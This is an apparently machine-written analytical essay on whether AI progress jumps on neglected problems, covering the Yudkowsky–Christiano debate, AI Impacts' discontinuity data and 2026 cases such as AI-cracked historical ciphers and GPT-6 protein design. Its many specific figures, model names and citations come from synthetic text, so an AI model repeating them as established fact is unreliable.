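Yudkowsky agreed that most of AlphaGo's parts were old. If one counts all the standard ingredients, down to multiplying tables of numbers, AlphaGo added very little to existing AI technology, yet it broke the trend in Go. He said it had many technical precursors, but "they wouldn't be smooth precursors on a graph of Go-playing ability". A program with 95% of another's ideas need not have 95% of its strength or its effect on the world. He observed that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

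The history of Go partly supports him. Facebook's Darkforest combined a move-predicting network with tree search, as AlphaGo did, and only matched the best older programs. But DeepMind's tests show that intermediate programs were possible. AlphaGo without its value network had about 40% of the full program's lead over Crazy Stone. If 50 well-funded teams had been working on Go in 2015, one of them would probably have entered a program like that, and the graph would have looked smoother. Christiano's argument would therefore also predict the lack of precursors, because so few people worked on Go.

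Yudkowsky's account of AlphaFold 2 is harder to reconcile with Christiano's. He thought that its many pieces had precedents, but that only DeepMind knew how to combine them into something so complicated without an example to follow. If so, more money for other groups might not have produced a rival. The quick success of David Baker's university group counts somewhat against this, but by then the group knew that such accuracy was possible and had heard an outline of how DeepMind reached it.

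Yudkowsky also doubted that investors act in time. While he was talking with Christiano, share prices were falling over the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property company he had been reading about for several weeks. He thought markets had also reacted slowly to Covid-19 and the mortgage crisis. If financial markets can react this late despite having many participants and low barriers to entry, he saw no reason to expect companies to invest in AI early and smoothly.

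Christiano pointed out that the market had fallen only 1.5% since the previous Friday, after drifting down 2.5% over two weeks. Yudkowsky replied that a fall of 2% was close to noise and that he had meant the wider swings around Evergrande. A few days of share prices aren't enough to tell whether companies will overlook a promising problem in AI.

Protein structure is better evidence, and it favours Yudkowsky. Drug companies had a lot to gain from predicted structures and still stayed out. The case fits the idea that progress jumps on neglected problems, but it is a counterexample to the idea that important problems don't stay neglected. Christiano needs both ideas to conclude that progress towards powerful AI will be smooth.

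Chess is the best evidence for Christiano. When he asked Yudkowsky what a graph of chess strength over time would look like, Yudkowsky guessed that it would rise a bit faster around Deep Blue, level off, and jump again with DeepMind's programs. Yudkowsky added that he had no strong opinion, and that DeepMind had been aiming for a general method more than for strength. Deep Blue left no visible jump in the long-run ratings. DeepMind's lead was about one year in chess, compared with more than ten in Go, and Christiano's argument implies such a difference because chess had many more developers.

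### Where a field ends

Hardly anyone was working on Go in 2014, but many people were working on AI as a whole. One reader of the debate objected that Go can therefore count as neglected or not under Christiano's theory, depending on where he draws the boundary of the field. Similarly, few people were building heavier-than-air machines when the Wright brothers began, but many were flying balloons and airships. After any jump, a defender of the theory could define the field as the winner's own method and call it neglected because nobody else was working on it.

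Part of the answer is that narrower fields should have more jumps. Suppose AI consisted of 100 equally important problems that advanced independently. A ten-year jump in one of them would move the average by a tenth of a year. Random variation in the average would be a tenth as large as in a single problem, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of problems. A jump in Go is therefore compatible with smooth progress in AI overall.

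This answer's weak point is its assumption that all the problems are equally important. The atomic bomb might be a small step in an average over all military technologies, but it mattered far more than most of them. If one problem in AI matters as much as all the rest together, a jump on that problem will not average out.

Grace also expected narrow trends to be jumpier than broad ones. For example, the top speed of Volkswagens should vary more than the top speed of all cars. But she then noticed that the opposite can happen when a narrow trend rises smoothly below the overall record for years and then overtakes it, bending the broader trend sharply upwards. This seems to have happened with rockets and the altitude record.

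Something similar happened with the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly about 1,600 miles. By then they were roughly four times as fast as the best liners, and the record jumped by 351 years' worth of progress. The crossing was hardly neglected, since a newspaper had offered a large cash prize and several crews were preparing to try. So a record can jump even when many people are competing for it, if progress doesn't count towards the record until it passes a threshold.

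Christiano has said he would be surprised if an obscure technology rapidly overtook the best existing one at a task many people care a lot about. He thinks this happens sometimes but accounts for a minority of progress. By this rule, the field includes every method used for the task, which leaves less room to redraw its boundary and lets one judge how crowded it is before seeing who wins. The table applies the rule to four of the cases with an earlier trend.

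| Task | Earlier effort | Newcomer's lead over the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Playing Go | A few small projects | 12–14 years (AlphaGo Zero) |
| Predicting protein structures | Low hundreds of academics, almost no company money | 3.4–9.2 years (AlphaFold 2) |
| Forecasting the weather accurately | Thousands of scientists with government budgets | 0–7 years (GraphCast) |
| Playing chess | Decades of work by companies and volunteers | 1 year (AlphaZero) |

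The leads are broadly in the order Christiano would predict, though four cases with such wide ranges are weak support. Protein structure fits only if one measures neglect by money and computing power instead of people. Even then, AlQuraishi credited DeepMind's organisation more than its resources, and a large grant would not have changed how an ordinary university department was organised.

Weather forecasting fits the neglect explanation on accuracy but not on energy use. The energy saving was equal to perhaps 20 years of ordinary progress. Possibly few forecasters had worked on making equally good forecasts with far less energy, because they had mostly used faster computers to make better ones. If so, one kind of improvement can be neglected even in a crowded field, and counting the people in the field won't reveal that.

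### Could cause run the other way?

Smooth progress might attract researchers rather than result from their numbers. If a problem can be solved through many small improvements, each useful on its own, ordinary researchers can contribute and earn a living from it, so many will join. If it can only be solved by a few large ideas, most people who try will make no progress and leave. The problem would then be neglected and progress on it would come in jumps, but the neglect would not have caused the jumps.

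Slow progress may have caused the neglect, and comparing chess with Go can't rule this out. Before 2006, faster processors helped chess programs far more than Go programs, so a programmer choosing between the two games in 2003 had good reason to pick chess. Similarly, entries to the StarCraft contests fell while the same three bots kept winning, and rose after new bots displaced them. People may have left because progress had stalled, though the publicity around AlphaGo could also explain some of the later growth.

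Protein structure does not fit this explanation well, because a large academic field kept working on it throughout the long plateau. Perhaps researchers stayed because the problem was important to biology, or because the easier targets gave them enough to publish.

The explanations have different implications for anyone considering funding a neglected problem. If neglect makes jumps possible, a large new project should often bring quick gains. If the problem is neglected because it needs a rare idea, most new projects will fail, and the few successes will look sudden. Too little data can have the same effect as a missing idea, and probably has in RNA structure, where extra attention has brought hardly any progress.

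Both explanations could be partly true. The size of a field's jumps may depend both on how much effort people put into it and on how large its undiscovered ideas are. More researchers would then make progress smoother on most problems, but a problem that depends on one large idea would still see a jump when someone found it.

Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a page of notes and questions, asks whether computer Go would still have jumped if there had been money in it. In theory, one could test this by recreating earlier conditions. The page compares this to a proposed experiment in which students with modern computers but only a 1970s or 1980s understanding of neural networks would try to match present-day results. A version for Go could give a large team only the ideas available in 2010 and see how far the team got.

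Two other questions on the page are whether progress was sudden inside DeepMind and how good its second-best design was. DeepMind's researchers may have seen steady improvement if they tried and discarded many designs, each slightly better than the last, but the company published ratings for too few versions to tell.

Christiano thinks that when something now seems to appear suddenly, the main reason is usually that a big private project worked on it for a long time before announcing anything. AlphaStar fits this pattern. Secrecy can therefore make progress look sudden to outsiders, however many people are working on the problem.

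### Effort scores for historical jumps

History has many more cases of jumps than AI does, but there is little data on effort. Grace left open whether more effort makes jumps rarer. AI Impacts' spreadsheet of findings on every jump has a column for whether a large spike in effort caused the jump, but that column appears to be empty. Another column is for guesses, from 1 to 5, at how much effort people were putting into the measure that jumped. It has scores only for the speed of crossing the Atlantic, which the researchers tracked separately for messages, passengers and military loads.

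| Event | Jump in years | Effort on messages | Effort on passengers | Effort on military loads | Clear break from the trend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbus's second voyage, 1493 | 1,465 | 1 | 3 | 1 | No |
| First telegraph cable, 1858 | 2,085 | 4 | | | Yes |
| Second telegraph cable, 1866 | 1,335 | 4 | | | Yes |
| Steamship Oregon, 1884 | 10 | | 4 | 1 | No |
| First non-stop flight, 1919 | 351 | | 3 | 3 | Yes |
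| Focke-Wulf Condor aircraft, 1938 | 19 | | 3 | 2 | No |
| Lockheed Constellation aircraft, 1945 | 25 | | 3 | 2 | No |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | About 500 | | | 3 | Yes |
| Concorde, 1970s | 19 | | 4 | | Partly |

Every clear break came in a measure with an effort score of 3 or 4, which counts against the idea that big jumps happen only where nobody is trying. Columbus's second voyage and the Oregon had the lowest scores, and neither was a clear break. For the voyage, the researchers noted that nobody had been trying and that the trend was too short.

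We still can't tell from these scores whether effort makes jumps less common, because they cover only the jumps. A fair comparison would also need scores for trends that stayed smooth. The scores also depend on what counts as effort. For example, the second telegraph cable scored 4 out of 5, although a lack of support had delayed it for years. Many people may have wanted faster messages while few were willing to pay for another cable.

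One pattern in AI Impacts' data supports Christiano's view. The researchers separated measures of a product's main purpose, such as how much cotton a worker can clean in a day, from measures of useful side features, such as a ship's size. The 16 side features averaged 4.6 jumps each, two of them large, while the six measures of main purpose averaged 0.3 jumps and had no large ones. People presumably work harder on a product's main purpose, so this is roughly what one would expect if effort smooths progress.

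The evidence for this difference is limited. Nineteen of the side-feature jumps are in the size of British warships, and they disappear if one expects those ships to grow along a hyperbola. Without them the average falls to 3.4, still far above 0.3, but the 0.3 is based on only two jumps. Grace adds that side features may be easier to measure, which would make their jumps easier to find. The researchers also looked at eight basic physical quantities, such as the brightness of lamps, that were not the main purpose of most related work either. Those averaged only one jump each, so something other than a lack of effort may explain why the side features of products jump so often. Testing whether neglect is the cause would require spending records for trends chosen without knowing which had jumped.

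## What the precedents imply for problems neglected today

The best figures on how often technologies jump come from trends selected based on whether they jumped, so the figures need adjusting before anyone applies them to a problem neglected today. Nobody has assembled a sample selected without regard to jumps. General-purpose AI models have also changed the question, because they now solve some neglected problems that no laboratory has taken up.

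### How often trends jump

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had one of at least a century. Twelve had a jump of at least a century that was a clear break from a clear trend, and ten events produced all of those jumps.

These figures are too high for an ordinary trend because the researchers started from inventions that sounded abrupt, such as the cotton gin, and then looked for trends those inventions might have broken. AI Impacts therefore treats its results as a loose upper bound. Even in this sample, almost half the trends had no ten-year jump. Penicillin, for example, produced none in American deaths from syphilis. However, the researchers followed some trends for only a limited period and may have missed jumps outside it, which would lower the figures.

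Forecasts cover a fixed period, so a yearly rate is more useful than the share of trends that ever jumped. Clear jumps of a century or more occurred at a rate of about 0.001 per trend per year, or about a 1% chance per trend per decade. This rate may be too low for today because some of the data go back thousands of years, to times when technology changed slowly. Measured per data point instead of per year, about one new record in 70 was a jump of this kind.

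AI Impacts studied two trends in AI, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, and neither had a ten-year jump. This is weak evidence about neglected problems, because chess had many developers and the image-recognition data went back only two years before AlexNet. Go was not one of the trends studied, and it would qualify as a ten-year jump only if AlphaGo and its successors count as a single advance.

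For AI as a whole, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that general capabilities will not jump suddenly while computing power and research effort grow gradually. The assumption matters to DeepMind because, if it holds, developers can test safety methods on each generation of systems before the next one arrives. It doesn't limit how fast progress could be in calendar time, because AI might speed up AI research.

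On a neglected problem, however, effort can increase suddenly. DeepMind greatly increased the people and computing power devoted to Go within about two years. The jump in Go is therefore compatible with the assumption, which does not rule out similar jumps elsewhere.

The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes for governments, described slow, rapid and extremely rapid AI progress as all possible. The 2026 edition found it plausible that progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue as before or accelerate dramatically. These ranges are little help in forecasting progress on a single problem, which can jump while AI as a whole keeps to its trend.

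### Forgotten failures

Well-funded laboratories made large gains after taking up five problems: DeepMind in Go, protein structure, StarCraft II and Stratego, and OpenAI in Dota 2. Because of the selection effect, someone who knew only these cases would conclude that such efforts always work.

Six other entries brought no clear jump in performance: IBM's and later DeepMind's in chess, DeepMind's in weather forecasting, Facebook's in Go and in the StarCraft contests, and Kakao Brain's in NetHack. Including them lowers the success rate to five in 11. If laboratories also tried ten other problems, failed and never publicised the work, the rate would be five in 21. With 40 such failures, it would be five in 51.

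| Entries counted | Large gain | Jump of ten years or more |
|---|---|---|
| The five successes | 100% | 20% |
| Adding six known disappointments | 45% | 9% |
| Adding ten forgotten failures as well | 24% | 5% |
| Adding 40 forgotten failures instead of ten | 10% | 2% |

The last column includes only Go. This is slightly harsh, because StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Stratego had no earlier trend to measure against, and AlphaFold's two entries might exceed ten years if combined.

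The numbers ten and 40 are invented, and nobody outside the laboratories can replace them with real ones, because companies announce their successes but have little reason to announce projects they have dropped. Some disappointments are well known because they were so expensive. Self-driving cars, for example, absorbed billions of dollars from many companies and still took far longer than most of them had promised. Outsiders don't hear about a cheap project that five people abandoned after a year. Quick successes on obscure problems may also go unnoticed, but laboratories have a motive to publicise those.

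Even a complete list of the problems that laboratories took up would overstate the chance of solving a neglected problem, because laboratories choose problems they expect to solve. DeepMind, for example, entered the protein structure contest when academic methods were already improving quickly. A foundation that chose neglected problems for their importance and paid a similar team to work on them should expect a lower success rate than DeepMind's.

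### Entry, speed and suddenness

People who predict a jump on a neglected problem are usually predicting three things: that a laboratory will take the problem up, that progress will then be fast, and that it will be sudden. Each prediction can be wrong separately, and the chance that all three are right is smaller than it seems.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a well-funded laboratory will start a dedicated project within five years. The known cases suggest a 45% chance that such a project leads to a large gain, and one in five of the large gains was a ten-year jump. Multiplying the three gives a 1.8% chance of such a jump. If the known cases leave out ten forgotten failures, the chance falls to about 1%. These inputs are rough, but a forecaster who says 30% because of AlphaGo's fame should be able to identify which of the three is so much higher.

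People often use evidence for one of these forecasts to support another. A company that has hired a team to work on a problem will probably enter the field, but that doesn't mean it will succeed. Facebook had a StarCraft team, and its bot came sixth. AlphaGo shows how much a good team can achieve once it starts, but it is little evidence of whether anyone will start.

Progress can also be fast without being sudden, as the land speed records and AlphaStar's three years of development showed. Researchers in a neglected field may care most about speed, since it determines whether their own work will soon be obsolete. Suddenness is the bigger worry for a government that needs time to respond, because fast progress is much easier to handle when the government can see it coming.

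This arithmetic assumes that there is little progress on a problem until someone takes it up. That was a fair assumption in the 2010s, when each of these programs did one thing or a few closely related things. AlphaGo, for example, could not play poker. The assumption is no longer safe, because OpenAI has won at NetHack without a project devoted to it.

### The ciphers of autumn 2026

Archives hold many old coded letters that nobody has deciphered. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer, keeps an online list of unsolved ones. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP story, reports that people using AI cracked most of the list in about a month, starting in mid-September.

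One of them was Carter Church, a 27-year-old AI engineer, who used GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The letter gave the positions of French and allied troops in two dozen lines of symbols. Deciphering it took six hours, while traditional methods might have taken weeks, and Church needed to learn very little about codebreaking. Others used models from Anthropic.

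Historical ciphers were neglected for lack of people to work on them. The traditional methods work but are slow, and Church says historians have more important things to do. "What AI mostly brings is persistence," he told AFP. General models overtook the specialised ones that researchers had been developing for ciphers, without any AI lab needing to take up the problem. The jump was sudden by any ordinary standard, but it can't be converted into years of earlier progress without a count of how many ciphers hobbyists used to solve each year.

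A codebreaker can usually tell when a solution is right, because the wrong key produces gibberish. This suits AI models, which are good at work that involves a lot of searching and testing, as Schneier (2026) observes in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*. Begeek's *Enigma : l’IA fait tomber deux messages historiques* (2026) describes a similar case, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic helped to break two wartime Enigma messages that had gone unsolved for years, partly by reproducing the machine's workings. Only seven known messages remain unbroken.

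The check is less reliable for very short texts, which can have more than one readable solution. Claude Fable 5.1 took 44 minutes to solve the cipher that Schneier discusses, which is about 370 years old and apparently only two lines long. One of his readers linked to a claimed refutation. Tomokiyo expects some of the hard ciphers on his list to remain unsolved for years, because there is too little related material for AI to work with.

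### Protein design

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Until then, specialised biology models had mostly done this work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence of binding for all five target proteins.

GPT-6.2's protein design results are good for a general model but unremarkable for the field. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) bound their targets in the laboratory. RFdiffusion, a specialised program, had a 19% success rate in its original 2023 paper. OpenAI replies that such rates depend heavily on how strictly researchers screen designs before testing them and on what they count as binding. That is fair, but GPT-6.2 also relied on specialised models to turn its three-dimensional shapes into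 amino acid sequences and choose which ones to test.

GPT-6.2 did better when it started from proteins that already worked. It rewrote the loops that six small antibodies use to bind their targets, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound. OpenAI also reports a computer test in which a model must design a protein around a given fragment. In that test, 43.7% of an unreleased model's designs met the requirements, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion.

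Anthropic had reported higher hit rates in August with a different method. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, explains that Claude produced working binders for 14 of 15 targets, with hit rates of roughly 22% to 35%, by running specialised programs that protein designers already use. Anthropic gave it a prompt of about 30,000 tokens, roughly 20,000 words, on how to manage such a project. The two companies' results aren't strictly comparable because the targets differed, but they suggest that a general model currently gets furthest when it can use good specialised tools, which neglected problems seldom have.

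### Coding agents on protein structure

In a December 2026 test, Zheng and colleagues had 12 coding agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic work without those tools on the protein targets from the 2024 CASP contest. The agents had a fixed amount of time and could not use other neural networks, including AlphaFold.

The best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged a GDT_TS of 56.9 when it could search databases of sequences and known structures, a score that usually means the overall shape is roughly right. Without the databases it averaged 24.1, about what a random prediction would get. The specialists are far ahead. The *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, which covers the same contest, found that entrants missed no target's overall fold.

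The agents came near AlphaFold 3's accuracy when the databases held a close relative of the target, but they scored less than half as much as AlphaFold 3 when a search found no match. The targets without a match are most like a neglected problem, because there is no similar answer to adapt.

The agents also lacked an easy way to check their work, whereas a codebreaker can check a candidate solution by reading it. The agents could score their attempts with Rosetta or a traditional physics formula, but when Zheng and colleagues used those scores to pick the better of two attempts by the same agent, they did barely better than chance.

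Ouyang argues in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that the models rely on memory. Their near-random scores without databases fit this view, but also show that their memory did not cover these targets. Ouyang mentions another benchmark in which general models beat the best automated methods from the early CASP contests under the same conditions. That would put them ahead of specialists in the 1990s but far behind DeepMind in 2020.

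### Did nobody target these problems?

Some of this progress may have been more deliberate than it looks. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, gave language models the beginnings of 668 proteins from little-studied families and asked for the next amino acid. Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time, but only 9% when Tu shuffled the sequence. It beat every open protein-sequence model that Tu ran. The GPT and Gemini models did barely better on the real sequences than on shuffled ones.

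Tu concludes that Anthropic trained its recent models on large numbers of protein sequences. Claude did better on families with more known sequences, as expected if it had learned from them. It is hard for outsiders to see a laboratory enter a field this way, because it can make a general model better at a subject by adding training data, without starting a project or telling anyone.

Deliberate training also no longer requires a lab like DeepMind. In *RumiFold*, three university researchers, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026), trained an existing chat model to predict protein structures from its own internal states. The model was about as accurate as SimpleFold, a dedicated program, and could also answer questions about what a protein does. The training gave a general model an ability that the untrained coding agents lacked, so targeting a problem still makes a large difference.

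Forecasters now have to add a second route to the earlier arithmetic. A neglected problem may advance suddenly because someone starts working on it, or because a general model becomes good enough at the skills it needs. The second route can affect many problems in the same month, as it did with those on Tomokiyo's list, and it seems more likely to help with problems that lacked patient workers than with those that lack data.

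### What to check

The four conditions of readiness are still a sensible checklist: an agreed way to score results, plentiful data or a simulator, recent ideas that worked, and a funder willing to support the work without a product in mind. General-purpose models change how to apply it.

How quickly a score can be computed matters as much as whether researchers agree on it. CASP's scores are excellent, but they require a measured structure, so an agent can't use them while making a new prediction. A forecaster should ask whether a program could distinguish a better answer from a worse one within minutes, and repeat this thousands of times. If so, general models may make progress on the problem even if no laboratory takes an interest in it.

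When a problem lacks data, the rate of new measurements can help predict when it will be ready. RNA structure still looks unready because laboratories measure so few new examples each year. How strongly drugs bind to proteins is also hard to predict today, but if the OpenBind project keeps to its five-year schedule, that schedule could indicate roughly when the shortage of examples will ease.

Recent progress deserves the most weight of the four. If a new method has just raised the best score on the problem itself, a well-funded team can probably build on it. Success on a problem that only looks similar is less reliable evidence, as NetHack showed.

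Willingness to pay is the hardest condition to observe, because companies can keep projects secret for years. Hiring from a small field is a useful sign of it, as DeepMind's hiring of Go specialists would have been.

It also helps to test each new general model on the problem and plot its scores, even while they are below the specialists' record. Grace gives the historical example of the ballistic missile, which has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, many times faster than the record-holding aircraft of the 1950s. The first missile to cross was therefore bound to break the speed record by centuries of normal progress. People could have predicted this by watching rockets improve faster than planes, but not from the speed record alone. Similarly, general models can improve steadily on a neglected problem for years without changing the best score.

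These checks can conflict. If OpenBind's data make binding strength predictable, drug companies and AI laboratories will probably all want to work on the problem. Entry and fast progress would then be likely, but a ten-year jump would be less likely because so many competitors would take the easy gains early.
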